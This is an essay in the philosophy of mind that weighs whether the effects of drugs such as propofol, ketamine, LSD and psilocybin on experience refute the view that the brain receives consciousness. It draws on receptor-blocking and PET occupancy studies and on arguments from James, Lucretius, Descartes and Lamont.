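# Do psychoactive drugs count against the view that the brain receives consciousness?

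## What the receiver view says and how drugs alter experience

Psychoactive drugs are chemicals that change a person's experience by acting on the brain. Wine can blur perception, and an anaesthetic can leave a patient with no experience of an operation. Many people conclude that the brain makes consciousness, because interfering with the brain so reliably interferes with consciousness. A minority of philosophers and scientists think instead that consciousness exists independently of the brain, which receives it roughly as a radio receives a broadcast. If they are right, drugs that act on the brain would still disturb experience. The dispute is part of the philosophy of mind, but much of the evidence comes from pharmacology and neuroscience.

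In an ordinary operation, an anaesthetist injects propofol, the most widely used intravenous anaesthetic in the world. According to the drug's FDA label, anaesthesia usually sets in within 40 seconds, about the time blood takes to get from the arm to the brain. The patient stops answering questions. An hour later the anaesthetist stops the infusion, the level of propofol in her blood falls, and she soon wakes. When a nurse asks what the hour was like, she says there was nothing between counting backwards and being in the recovery room.

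On the production view, brain activity generates or constitutes consciousness, so there is no experience without a brain. On this view, propofol disrupted the activity that the patient's experience required, and if her report is right, her consciousness stopped for an hour rather than continuing elsewhere.

On the receiver view, which philosophers also call the transmission theory, consciousness exists independently of the brain, which receives, shapes and expresses it. On this view, propofol stopped the patient's brain from receiving consciousness, while the source continued. The view leaves open whether the patient experienced anything in the meantime. The psychologist William James, in *Human Immortality* (1898), supposed that when a brain stops permanently, its particular stream of consciousness vanishes from the natural world, but the source stays intact and consciousness might continue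 there "in ways unknown to us".

The filter view is a version of the receiver view in which the brain mainly restricts a wider consciousness, so weakening the restriction should widen experience. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, whom James quotes at length, held that matter limits consciousness rather than producing it. The patient is difficult for this view to explain, because propofol impaired her brain and should therefore have widened her experience, yet she reports nothing. A filter theorist can answer that propofol closes the filter further, or that her experience did widen but left no trace in memory. Neither answer is absurd, but each adds an assumption. A plain receiver theorist needs neither, because an impaired receiver can simply stop receiving, as a broken radio does.

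Filter theorists disagree about whether brain activity lets more consciousness through or less. James thought that the barrier drops when the brain is fully active and that little gets past it in heavy sleep. The novelist Aldous Huxley, who called the brain a "reducing valve", supposed instead that mescaline lets more in by inhibiting ordinary brain activity. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* reprints the 1953 letter in which he made this suggestion.

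### One comparison, several metaphysics

The receiver view is a claim about what the brain does, which makes it different from dualism, the claim that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. A dualist can believe that the brain produces consciousness. James allowed for this in a note to his lecture. If feelings are made of one kind of stuff and physical facts of another, he wrote, the brain might still bring the stuff of consciousness into being. Or the stuff might exist already, in which case brains either gather scattered particles of it into a mind or divide some larger consciousness into finite minds. James defended the idea of division, and most later writers mean this version when they compare the brain to a receiver or a filter. A believer in individual souls could also use the comparison, with each brain tuned to one soul and no larger consciousness.

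Idealists, who think that reality is mental at bottom, brains included, use it too. *The spiritual core of the hard problem* (2025) cites the contemporary philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, whose "analytic idealism" treats the brain as a complex filter that shapes experience. The radio comparison can only be loose here, because idealists don't regard the brain as non-mental equipment standing between a mind and the world. James saw that his theory led naturally towards idealism but denied that it required idealism. It required only something mental that exists before our minds and is larger than they are, which could be one mind or many.

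Rouleau and Cimino (2022) offer a version with nothing spiritual in it. In *A Transmissive Theory of Brain Function*, they argue that brain tissue responds directly to electromagnetic fields and light from outside the skull, and that some brain functions may depend on such signals. They think a brain could be partly productive and partly transmissive. This claim is much weaker than the receiver view, because outside fields might well alter the activity of neurons without carrying any experience, much as a magnet held against an old television distorts the picture without broadcasting a programme. Rouleau and Cimino also mention the Nobel laureate John Eccles, who proposed that particles called "psychons", which nobody has ever measured, carry information from outside the brain to neurons.

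So refuting souls or idealism would not refute the receiver view, because what unites its defenders is the denial that the brain makes consciousness. That denial is unpopular in neuroscience, and *A bioelectromagnetic hypothesis of chronic primary pain* (2026), which adopts the transmission theory, concedes that it is a minority position. Philosophers are more divided about the mind in general. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, cites a survey in which 51.9% of philosophers called themselves physicalists and 32.1% non-physicalists. Those figures don't show how many favor production or reception, though, since plenty of non-physicalists think that brains generate minds.

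### What a missing memory leaves open

The word "consciousness" covers both a level and contents, and drugs can alter either. The level is whether, and how far, someone is conscious at all. The contents are what the person experiences, such as a red rose, a pain in the knee, or the sense that the walls are moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) makes a similar distinction for single mental states, between what makes a state conscious and what gives it its particular content. Propofol at surgical doses mainly affects the level, while LSD leaves people awake and transforms the contents. An argument from drugs against the receiver view may rest on either kind of change, and a reply that explains the loss of consciousness may not explain a change in its contents.

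Experience is also different from the signs by which other people detect it. Nobody can directly observe another person's experience, so researchers rely mostly on what people say about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and otherwise on behaviour and bodily responses. In *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, Chauhan and Khan (2026) separate three things that anaesthetists often treat as one. They define consciousness as subjective experience of any kind, connectedness as experience of one's surroundings, and responsiveness as overt behaviour. A dreamer is conscious but disconnected, while a patient paralysed by a drug might be conscious and connected but unable to respond.

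People may also fail to report an experience because they don't remember it. Masi describes "twilight" sedation, under which patients respond to instructions and carry out tasks but can't recall any of it afterwards. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, points out that a person can report an experience later only if it occurred, the brain stored it, and the memory is still available after recovery. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* uses an intermediate category, "white reports", for people who woke with a strong impression of having experienced something while unresponsive.

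The patient's report of "nothing" is therefore compatible with at least three possibilities. She may have had no experience, dreamed and forgotten the dream, or been aware of the operation and forgotten it. Anaesthetists take the last possibility seriously because, as *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states* (2022) reports, some patients under general anaesthesia squeeze a hand on command and remember nothing later. Her report is thus not a direct observation of absent consciousness, though a receiver theorist would be hasty to assume she had experiences for which there is no evidence.

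### How the drugs work

Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. These bind to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that alter its activity when the right molecule attaches. Most psychoactive drugs act on receptors. An agonist activates a receptor, as the natural transmitter would. An antagonist prevents that activation, often by occupying the transmitter's binding site. A modulator binds elsewhere on the receptor and strengthens or weakens its response to the transmitter.

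A drug's effect depends on its dose, because a larger dose generally occupies more receptors, and on its affinity, or how tightly it binds. Pharmacologists express affinity as the concentration at which a drug would occupy half of the receptors, so a smaller number means tighter binding. The effects are mostly reversible because the drug doesn't destroy the receptor, and ordinary signalling resumes as the body removes the drug.

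Alcohol and sedatives are the most familiar group. Alcohol acts on many targets in the brain. Among other effects, it strengthens the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and weakens that of glutamate, its main excitatory one. A couple of drinks change mood and judgement. Larger amounts impair speech and memory formation, so a drinker can hold a conversation and not remember it the next morning, and a large enough dose causes a coma. One substance can therefore change the contents of consciousness first and, at higher doses, its level. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, also strengthen GABA's effect. They act on the GABA-A receptor, which is also propofol's main target, but propofol seems to bind at a different site, according to the review *Remimazolam*.

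Doctors use general anaesthetics to make patients unresponsive and, as far as anyone can tell, unconscious during surgery. It is fairly clear how one of these drugs, propofol, acts at the receptor, and *Breaking the Limitations of 'Milk'* (2026) describes the steps. When GABA binds to a GABA-A receptor, a channel opens and chloride ions flow into the neuron. This shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane and makes the neuron less likely to fire. Propofol strengthens the receptor's response to GABA and keeps the channel open for longer.

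It is much less clear how that leaves a patient experiencing nothing. According to the FDA label, the mechanism of propofol, and of all general anaesthetics, is "poorly understood". Kordas finds that local activity often survives while communication between regions breaks down, so anaesthesia doesn't simply switch the brain off. Sedation and amnesia also have somewhat different bases. Kordas cites experiments with another anaesthetic, etomidate, in which deleting one subtype of GABA-A receptor weakened the amnesia more than the sedation.

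Ketamine is an anaesthetic that behaves differently enough to need a group of its own. Its main action is to block the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors for glutamate. Blocking an excitatory receptor ought to quieten the brain, one would think. But on an influential model that Chauhan and Khan describe, low doses of ketamine mostly affect inhibitory neurons, and the cells that these normally hold back become more active. They give approximate ranges for what follows as the dose rises:

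- At 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, ketamine relieves pain and mildly alters perception and thought.
- At 0.5 to 1 milligram, people feel detached from their body, their surroundings and themselves, a state that doctors call dissociation.
- At 1 to 2 milligrams, they stop responding, and surgery becomes possible.

The boundaries overlap and vary from person to person, and patients who behave similarly can give very different reports. An unresponsive patient on ketamine may look much like one on propofol, but patients waking from ketamine often describe vivid dreams.

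The classic psychedelics, which include LSD, psilocybin (from "magic mushrooms"), DMT and mescaline, alter experience mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor. *Trip killers* (O'Mahony, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that these drugs differ widely in how tightly they bind to the receptor and how long their effects last. LSD binds at about 1.5 to 5 nanomolar and mescaline, much more weakly, at about 10,000, which helps to explain why people measure LSD in millionths of a gram. The effects of inhaled or injected DMT last 15 to 30 minutes, and those of LSD last 6 to 12 hours.

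The best evidence that this receptor matters comes from blocking it. Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022), in *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, gave 24 healthy volunteers 100 micrograms of LSD on two days. An hour later, each volunteer took ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, on one day and a placebo on the other, in random order and without being told which. The experience lasted 8.5 hours on average with the placebo and 3.5 hours with ketanserin. Four hours after the LSD, volunteers rated the strength of the drug effect at 80% with the placebo and 9% with ketanserin. Ketanserin reduced the effects without changing how much LSD was in the volunteers' blood over time, as one would expect if those effects depend on access to the receptor.

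Ketanserin also binds to some adrenaline and histamine receptors, and it was given too late to reduce the peak of the experience significantly. But in the study *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, another group of researchers gave ketanserin together with LSD, and it fully blocked both the subjective effects and the changes in the brain scans. However, Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček (2025) remark in *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* that knowing the receptor reveals very little about the drugs' complex effects on the brain as a whole.

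### The argument from drugs

Set out bare, the argument that many people draw from these facts goes like this:

1. Alcohol, anaesthetics, ketamine and psychedelics change people's experience, and some of them seem to stop it.
2. They do this by changing what happens in the brain.
3. So experience depends on the brain.
4. If experience depends on the brain in this way, then the brain produces experience.
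5. So the brain produces experience.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the first three lines. Line 3 is the claim of functional dependence, that experience changes when the brain changes, whatever the reason. James asked his audience to accept for the hour that thought is a function of the brain, and argued only that organs can have functions other than producing. In *The brain doesn't create consciousness*, a recent defence of the filter view, Marshall also grants that drugs and blows to the head alter experience, but replies, "Dependence is not the same as production."

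Line 4, the step from dependence to production, is the disputed one. Masi thinks that people who accept it are confusing correlation with causation. That seems wrong, at least for drugs. Becker and colleagues assigned ketanserin, which blocks the receptors, at random, and the trips got shorter. Changes in the brain therefore do cause changes in experience, which a receiver theorist can accept. The trouble with line 4 is that causing changes in a thing differs from making it. Closing a tap stops the water, for example, but as Marshall points out, the tap doesn't make the water.

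Line 4 is therefore false as a general rule about dependence, and the argument fails as a strict proof. Someone who holds the production view can drop the rule and argue instead that production best explains what drugs do to experience. The tap example doesn't refute this claim. We know that taps don't make water because we can trace the pipe back to a reservoir, but nobody has traced consciousness to a source outside the head.

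## The case that drug effects show the brain produces consciousness

The argument that production best explains drugs' effects on experience is much older than pharmacology. In *Munro's Lucretius Book III*, a translation of the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, the Roman poet Lucretius asks why a drinker's legs give way, his tongue falters and his mind clouds over once wine has spread through his veins. The only explanation he can see is that wine disorders the soul inside the body.

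Lucretius, writing in the first century BC, wanted to cure his readers of the fear of death by showing that the soul dies with the body. He argued from the effects of wine that if a moderate cause can disorder a thing, a slightly stronger one would destroy it. According to a note in Dickinson College Commentaries, the Latin comes close to "as soon as" a stronger cause gets in. He also argued that doctors can alter a mind as they can alter a body, and that altering anything means adding, removing or rearranging parts. He thought nothing immortal would allow that.

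Lucretius also anticipates a reply from people who believe that souls pass from body to body. They might say that "the mind grows weakly in a weakly body", so the weakness belongs to the body and the soul is unharmed. He calls this a subterfuge and answers that a soul that changes so completely has lost its former life and sense anyway.

Not all of this holds up, because disorder isn't always a step towards destruction. A gust of wind can set a bell swinging without coming close to breaking it. Lucretius also didn't think that the brain produces the mind. He thought the mind was a body of very fine particles in the chest. The effects of wine could hardly have shown him that he had the wrong place, since alcohol spreads throughout the body. But he did see that chemicals affect the mind much as they affect the legs and tongue, and he had a neat argument against anything like a filter. If the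 soul looks out through the eyes as through open doors, he argued, it should see better once the eyes are removed, just as we would see more through a doorway if the doors and their frame were taken out.

The neurologist Steven Novella makes the modern case in *Brain As Receiver Is Still Wrong* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2026). He writes that there seems to be no limit to how far people can alter mental function by altering the brain. He adds that nobody has found a mental function without a neural cause, or a part of the brain that picks up outside signals. He therefore calls the view that the mind is the brain "far and away, the best inference from all available data".

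"No limit" has to mean that for every mental function, some change in the brain will alter it, not that neurologists can bring about any change they like. This matters because someone who believes in an independent mind might hope that brain damage leaves a core untouched, perhaps reasoning or the sense of self. Novella's examples are strokes, which can take away language, spatial reasoning or even the feeling that an arm is one's own. His conclusion is stronger than the claim that the brain produces consciousness, which even a dualist can accept. He has also argued that damage to a television can't change a programme's plot, but that challenge concerns the content of thoughts and needs separate treatment.

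### Why drugs are better evidence than strokes

Novella could have made a stronger case with drugs than with strokes. Strokes happen without warning, usually to people nobody was studying, so researchers seldom have careful measurements from the day before. The affected blood vessels determine where the damage occurs, so researchers can't choose which brain region to test. Recovery can take months, and the brain may reorganise in the meantime, so when an ability returns, it is hard to tell whether the original tissue is working again. Researchers also can't ethically cause strokes in randomly chosen volunteers.

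Researchers can run controlled experiments with drugs that they can't run with strokes. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, each volunteer took LSD once with ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, and once with a placebo, so differences in age, temperament or belief between volunteers can't explain the result. The changes also reverse as the drug clears, with the amount of LSD in the blood halving about every four hours.

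Researchers can also vary the dose. In *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, 16 people took mescaline in doses from 100 to 800 milligrams, and the effects grew across the whole range. A response that grows with each increase is much harder to dismiss as coincidence, or as a general upset from feeling unwell, than a single change in experience after a single dose.

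Poor blinding is the main weakness of this evidence. All 16 participants in the mescaline trial recognised the 800-milligram dose afterwards, and 15 recognised the 400-milligram dose. People who know they have taken a strong psychedelic may report what they expect to feel, so the reports at high doses could be somewhat inflated. Expectation explains the blocking experiments less well, because people in them know they may have swallowed a psychedelic and then feel little or nothing. When the participants took mescaline with ketanserin, four of the 16 believed they had taken only 100 or 200 milligrams of mescaline.

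Strokes still have one advantage over drugs, because a scan shows which tissue the patient has lost. A swallowed drug reaches the whole brain and the rest of the body, so researchers have to find out by other means where it produces its effects.

### Blocking the receptor before the drug arrives

If psychedelics alter experience by activating the serotonin 2A receptor, blocking the receptor beforehand should prevent the change, even though the psychedelic still reaches the brain. Swiss researchers published the first test in people in 1998. In sessions a month apart, they gave five volunteers a placebo, 20 milligrams of ketanserin, which blocks the receptor, or 40 milligrams of ketanserin. Seventy-five minutes later, the volunteers took either psilocybin, at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or another placebo. A questionnaire then measured blissful loss of boundaries, changes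 in vision, and frightening dissolution of the self.

Psilocybin raised all three scores when it followed the placebo. The smaller dose of ketanserin cut the increases by about 50 to 70%. The larger dose abolished the effects in four of the five people, but the fifth still noticed slight distortions of time and space. This fits the finding, reported by O'Mahony and colleagues in their review of drugs that can end a trip, that about 10 milligrams of ketanserin occupies half of the receptors. Because five people is a tiny sample, the researchers tested the larger dose on ten more, and it reduced the scores by 87 to 96%.

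The researchers also tried two antipsychotic drugs, each on another five volunteers. Haloperidol, which mainly blocks dopamine receptors, didn't affect the visual changes. It reduced the blissful effects but made the frightening ones worse. Risperidone, which blocks both dopamine and serotonin 2 receptors, prevented almost all of psilocybin's effects at the higher dose. So an antipsychotic has to block the right receptor to cancel psilocybin's effects.

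One measurement in the experiment didn't rely on the volunteers' descriptions of their experiences. They had to remember where a circle had appeared on a screen and touch the place ten seconds later. Psilocybin slowed their responses, and both ketanserin and risperidone prevented the slowing. This is reassuring, but those who slowed most didn't reliably have the strangest experiences, so the task doesn't measure the psychedelic experience itself.

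The comparable experiment with LSD came in 2017, from Katrin Preller, Franz Vollenweider and colleagues in Zurich. IBTimes UK reports that 22 participants each had one session with a placebo, one with LSD, and one with LSD and ketanserin. UZH's *LSD alters perception via serotonin receptors* reports that they first sorted 30 pieces of music into those that meant something to them and those that didn't. On LSD, they found personal meaning in music they had called meaningless. When they had taken the blocker ketanserin first, this effect and the other psychological changes disappeared.

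The result surprised Preller because in animals LSD also stimulates other receptors, including a dopamine receptor that researchers had suspected of causing the euphoria. The result also extends Novella's point, because blocking one kind of receptor was enough to stop LSD from changing how much the music mattered to the listeners, which seems a more intimate part of the mind than eyesight or balance.

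*Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, a 2018 trial from the same laboratory, again found that ketanserin blocked the effects of LSD. It also found that the pattern of changes in connectivity across the cortex matched the places where the gene for the serotonin 2A receptor is most active. The match deserves some caution, because the pattern depended heavily on whether the researchers first subtracted the signal common to the whole brain.

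Ketanserin seems to have removed the LSD experience while leaving at least one other effect of the drug in place. In Becker and colleagues' trial, volunteers' levels of BDNF, a protein that helps neurons grow and adapt, rose after LSD whether or not they had taken ketanserin. Like the unchanged levels of LSD in the blood, this is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that ketanserin stops LSD from working altogether, for instance by keeping it out of the brain. The trial had no session without LSD, so the BDNF levels could only be compared with those from earlier in the day.

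### Counting the occupied receptors

A blocking experiment shows that a type of receptor matters, but not where in the brain it matters, because the blocker travels throughout the body. Positron emission tomography (PET) can help show where. Researchers inject a slightly radioactive tracer that binds to the receptor and measure how much of it settles in each part of the brain. Then they give the drug and scan again. The drug now occupies some of the receptors, so less of the tracer binds. The percentage drop in binding is the drug's occupancy.

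Madsen, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Psychedelic effects of psilocybin correlate with serotonin 2A receptor occupancy*, scanned eight healthy volunteers who had taken capsules containing 3 to 30 milligrams of psilocybin without knowing the dose. The volunteers rated the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10 every 20 minutes. In the first scan, about an hour after the capsules, psilocin (the active substance the body makes from psilocybin) occupied 43 to 72% of the serotonin 2A receptors in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Five volunteers had a second scan almost six hours after the capsules, when occupancy had fallen to between 2 and 47%.

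Occupancy followed the amount of psilocin in the blood closely. If C is the concentration in micrograms per litre, the curve that fitted best was

occupancy = 76.6% × C / (1.95 + C).

This curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, as expected when molecules compete for a limited number of binding sites. At 1.95 micrograms per litre, psilocin reaches half its maximum occupancy, or about 38% of the receptors, and at 10 micrograms it occupies about 64%. The curve accounted for 92% of the variation in occupancy. The dose people swallowed predicted occupancy less well, because bodies differ in how they process the drug. One volunteer had 66% occupancy after 12 milligrams, while another had 60% after 24.

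The experience became more intense as receptor occupancy rose, slowly at low occupancy and faster at high occupancy. The curve fitted to occupancy accounted for 81% of the variation in intensity, while blood levels accounted for only 35%. This is limited evidence that occupancy predicts intensity much better than blood levels do, because the researchers used differently shaped curves for the two comparisons and had only thirteen scans. They also had no placebo session. The volunteers stopped giving ratings before the second scan ended, so the researchers asked whether anything had changed and then carried the last rating forward.

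A more basic weakness of this correlation is that some other receptor might cause the experience. If that receptor's occupancy also rose and fell with the psilocin in the blood, serotonin 2A occupancy would track the experience without causing it. The blocking experiments make this unlikely, because ketanserin mostly eliminates the experience while the psychedelic remains in the body. PET adds a measurement inside the brain, which the blocking experiments lack, so the case for a causal route rests on both kinds of study.

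Other scans broadly agree, although they are just as small. *Molecular and Functional Imaging Studies of Psychedelic Drug Action* describes an earlier study in which 11 men took 20 milligrams of psilocybin. The tracer's uptake fell by about half across much of the cortex, and men with a larger fall in one frontal region reported a more altered state. In *Human Cortical Serotonin 2A Receptor Occupancy by Psilocybin*, four volunteers on a lower dose had an average occupancy of 39.5%, though it varied markedly between them. Psychedelics make mice twitch their heads, and *Animal models in psychedelic research* reports that mice on psilocybin twitch most at 44 to 62% occupancy, which is within the 40 to 70% range associated with psychedelic effects in people.

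The same review identifies gaps in the evidence. No one has reported an occupancy curve for LSD in any living animal, including humans. For DMT, a recent study of rats found no measurable occupancy, even with high levels of the drug in the brain. This is a problem because DMT is thought to work through this receptor, like the other classic psychedelics. The scanning method may be at fault, but for now the evidence is most complete for psilocybin.

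It is also uncertain how much of a trip a single type of receptor can explain. People report different kinds of visual effects from different psychedelics, and *A novel method for quantitative analysis of subjective experience reports* takes this as a sign that several receptors contribute. *Knowledge gaps in psychedelic medicalisation* is more sceptical about such differences. It says that 20 milligrams of psilocybin and 0.1 milligrams of LSD feel roughly the same, and that comparisons so far have found no difference that other researchers could replicate, except in how long the effects last. Either answer is compatible with the production view, since more receptors would just give the drugs more ways to alter consciousness through the brain.

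### From a causal route to the best explanation

The experiments establish that psilocybin, LSD and mescaline change experience largely by activating serotonin 2A receptors. Researchers know much less about the steps between the receptor and the experience. In *David Nutt: entropy explains consciousness*, the pharmacologist David Nutt suggests an explanation for the coloured geometric patterns that people often see. The visual cortex normally builds a scene out of simple shapes, colours and movements. Nutt thinks that psychedelics probably disrupt the neurons that handle the later stages of this process, so people see the simple elements themselves. If he is right, the brain's wiring explains why people see patterns of that kind, as well as why they see anything odd.

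Nutt was replying to Bernardo Kastrup, the idealist who treats the brain as a filter. Nutt thinks neuroscience can explain psychedelic experience without an untestable metaphysics. He grants that more complex brain waves probably don't explain the experience directly. He thinks it more likely that the drug does something else to the brain that changes both the brain waves and the experience.

The argument for the production view is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting, at least for now, whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. If brain activity generates or constitutes experience, then a chemical that changes the right activity should change experience, a larger dose should usually change it more, and an antidote should undo the change. No part of the mind should be immune. Researchers have found roughly that, and the production theorist needs nothing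 besides the brain to explain it. The receiver theorist can accept the same findings but also needs a source of consciousness and some link between that source and the neurons. Novella objects that nobody has found either, though how much this should count against the receiver view depends on questions about simplicity and probability.

This is a good argument, and many neuroscientists find it convincing, but the receptor experiments don't establish its conclusion on their own. In the 1998 experiment, ketanserin alone had no effect on any of the three scores, and the volunteers were awake and normally conscious with most of these receptors blocked. So the experiments show that activating the receptor with a drug changes an experience that is already going on, but they don't show what makes a person conscious in the first place. A production theorist has to turn to anaesthetics for evidence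 about that.

They also leave open the step from dependence to production, and more trials of the same design won't close it, however large they are.

Physiologists once had a similar problem in working out whether the kidneys make urea or only remove it from the blood. Failing kidneys excrete less urea, which is consistent with both explanations. In the early 1820s Jean-Louis Prévost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas removed the kidneys from animals and found urea building up in the blood, which showed that the body makes urea elsewhere and the kidneys clear it away. Giving the animals drugs that acted on the kidneys, at any dose, could not have settled the question so clearly.

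Novella's remark that there is no evidence of mental function without brain function comes closest to such a test for consciousness, and it carries some weight. But a chemist can find urea in a blood sample, whereas we usually learn about an experience by asking the person who had it, and someone without a working brain can't answer, whichever view is right.

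## The case that a receiver would show the same effects

Lucretius thought it was an evasion to reply that the body is to blame when the mind weakens along with it. René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances, defended much the same reply in 1641, and people who compare the brain to a receiver still rely on it.

Descartes was answering Pierre Gassendi, a priest who, like Lucretius, admired the philosopher Epicurus. Their exchange appears in modern English in Gassendi and Descartes's *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006). Gassendi asked whether the mind isn't weak when the body is weak. He challenged Descartes to prove that he could think independently of his body, and so could never be disturbed by the thick fumes that sometimes affect the brain. Gassendi pointed out that Descartes had never been without his body, and so had never had a thought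 apart from it.

Descartes accepted that the mind works less well in an infant's body and that wine can slow it down. He thought this showed only that the mind uses the body as an instrument while the two are joined. A craftsman works badly with a faulty tool, but it does not follow that his knowledge of his craft comes from the good condition of his tools.

This is logically right, but the comparison is persuasive partly because we already know that craftsmen exist apart from their tools. We can watch a carpenter put down his chisel and explain how to cut a joint, but nobody has watched a mind work without a brain. Descartes didn't need the comparison to show that the mind is distinct from the body, because he thought he had proved this elsewhere in the *Meditations*. He told Gassendi that anyone who accepts a claim as true should prove it. Few philosophers now accept Descartes's proof,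 so anyone who uses his comparison needs a different proof.

Gassendi also doubted that anyone thinks during deep sleep. Descartes replied that an embodied mind can remember its past thoughts only through traces in the brain, and that a sleeping brain is in a poor state to receive them. The same reply could apply to a patient who remembers nothing from their time on propofol.

Drunkenness creates a further difficulty for the comparison. A carpenter with a blunt chisel can see that the joint is bad and blame the chisel, but a drunk man often thinks he is driving well, so alcohol seems to affect the craftsman as well as the tool. The philosopher Paul Churchland made a similar objection in 1984. Alcohol and narcotics can cripple rational thought, but damage to the brain should leave reason and emotion fairly safe if an immaterial soul does the reasoning and feeling, and needs the brain only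 to bring in sensations and carry out decisions.

In *Rebuttal to Keith Augustine's Attack of "Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?"*, Carter quotes this passage and correctly answers that William James and F. C. S. Schiller never gave the brain such a small role. On their view, the brain helps shape consciousness itself, so a drug could in principle affect any part of ordinary mental life.

### James's kettle, crossbow and prism

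James defended life after death even though he spoke as a physiological psychologist and told his audience that his own feeling about immortality had "never been of the keenest order". He granted that "brain-stimulants and poisons change the quality of our ideas", and that a blow to the head can leave someone unconscious or without memories. He thought research in laboratories and hospitals had only added detail to what everyone already knew.

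His disagreement was over the word "function". When physiologists call thought a function of the brain, James argued, they have one kind of function in mind and overlook two others:

- A productive function creates its effect, as a kettle makes steam.
- A releasing function removes an obstacle. The trigger of a crossbow frees the string, and the bow springs back to its natural shape.
- A transmissive function passes on something that already exists, often in a changed form. A prism bends light without making it, and the keys of an organ let air into the pipes without making the air.

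James suggested that brains might be thin places in a veil, through which a larger mental reality comes in limited and distorted forms. The form would depend on the brain's state at the time. He wrote that on this theory "the brain would be the independent variable" and the mind would vary with it.

That makes his theory very hard to challenge with evidence from drugs. Suppose someone breathes on a camera lens, which transmits light but doesn't produce it. The picture blurs, and more breath makes it blurrier. The blur goes away as the moisture evaporates, and an anti-fog coating applied beforehand prevents it. The experiments with psychedelics followed the same pattern. Larger doses of mescaline had larger effects, the effects of LSD wore off, and the blocker ketanserin prevented most of the experience.

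James expected his audience to reply that production was simpler and more scientific. He answered that science, strictly understood, shows only "concomitant variation", meaning that two things change together. For example, when currents pass through the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, a person sees things. Production and transmission are both hypotheses added to that observation, and he thought nobody could describe how either would work. We understand how a kettle makes steam because water and steam both consist of moving molecules, but brain activity and feelings seem to be completely different sorts of thing. If a materialist demanded to know how a brain could transmit consciousness, James advised his audience to ask how a brain could produce it. He concluded that, "for polemic purposes", the two theories were "exactly on a par".

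William James was right that nobody had explained how the brain could produce consciousness, and nobody has yet. Neuroscientists know a good deal about which brain activity goes with which experience, but they can't explain why any of it feels like anything. But James's view that science only records which things change together is too narrow. Physiologists worked out that the kidneys clear urea from the blood and don't make it, which went well beyond recording that two things change together, and nobody considers that metaphysics. Also, even if two theories both lack a mechanism, one can be more probable than the other.

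Novella illustrates this last point in an earlier post, *The Brain Is Not a Receiver* (2014). He imagines an invisible fairy in the wall who draws energy from the wires and makes the light herself, so that the bulb is only a conduit. Nobody can prove that she doesn't exist, but she is unnecessary. A receiver theorist can fairly object that we know how a hot filament gives off light but don't know how neurons give rise to experience. Still, not understanding filaments wouldn't have given anyone a reason to believe in the fairy.

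James also thought the transmission theory avoids "multiplying miracles", because consciousness that already exists doesn't have to begin from nothing in every new brain. This is partly right, since a receiver theorist doesn't have to explain how consciousness arises from matter that has none. But each brain still has to draw a private mind out of the larger source, and James admitted that this process was unimaginable. The theory therefore seems to leave just as many events unexplained, though each may be less mysterious.

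### Lamont on the coloured glass

The philosopher Corliss Lamont took the opposite side in *The illusion of immortality* (1935). He held that the sciences had shown the mind to be a productive function of the body, "and not merely transmissive", and illustrated this with James's kettle. His evidence included that mental powers grow with the complexity of the nervous system, and that specific changes in mental life follow specific changes in the brain. He also accepted that mental states change the body, as when a decision moves an arm.

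The philosopher C. J. Ducasse uses that last admission in *A Critical Examination of the Belief in a Life After Death*. He argues that if such effects make the mind a product of the body, then the effects in the other direction make bodily states a product of the mind. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that the body produces the mind just because the body affects it. But it shouldn't trouble someone who thinks a decision is itself brain activity, since then one part of the body is moving another.

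Lamont's best-known objection is to James's comparison of the brain to coloured glass. Lamont wrote that if the body is the glass, then the living personality is the coloured light that comes through it. Light in general will go on existing after the glass breaks, but those particular red or blue rays won't.

Carter calls this a "silly non sequitur". He says it doesn't follow that a prism produces light, or that the light couldn't pass through a different prism later. He is right that the objection doesn't refute the transmission theory. But Lamont was arguing against immortality. According to Internet Infidels' *The Case Against Immortality* (1997), he meant by this the survival of an individual personality with its memory and sense of self essentially intact. His objection to that kind of survival is strong. A second piece of red glass would give red light again, but it is hard to see why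 anyone should regard that light as the return of the first beam.

James had answered a similar complaint decades earlier. Many critics had objected that only an impersonal consciousness would survive on his theory, so he replied in the preface to a later printing. He wrote that each person might have a larger self beyond the visible world, and that earthly consciousness might be an extract from it. The brain would leave marks on that larger self, much as the stubs in a cheque book record the cheques torn out. Together these marks might preserve the memories of a life, and James thought that psychologists since John Locke had meant nothing more than this by personal survival.

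This is ingenious, but it changes the comparison. James now needs the brain to affect the source, and the source to store memories, but coloured glass does not affect the sun. He conceded that the metaphor did not explain how any of this would happen, and that the picture was closer to reincarnation than to the Christian idea of immortality. He claimed only that personal survival was compatible with the brain's role in ordinary thought, and he probably established that.

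The dispute over drugs doesn't depend on the answer, anyway. Consciousness could come from outside the brain and still lose everything personal at death.

### Schiller's reversal

Schiller had put the matter more boldly than James, in passages that James reprints from the 1891 first edition of *Riddles of the Sphinx* (1910). He thought materialists had noticed a real connection between matter and consciousness but had it backwards: "Matter is not that which produces Consciousness, but that which limits it". In his view, a simple body lets through only a little intelligence, and a complex one lets through more. This would explain why mental powers grow with the complexity of the nervous system, as Lamont points out.

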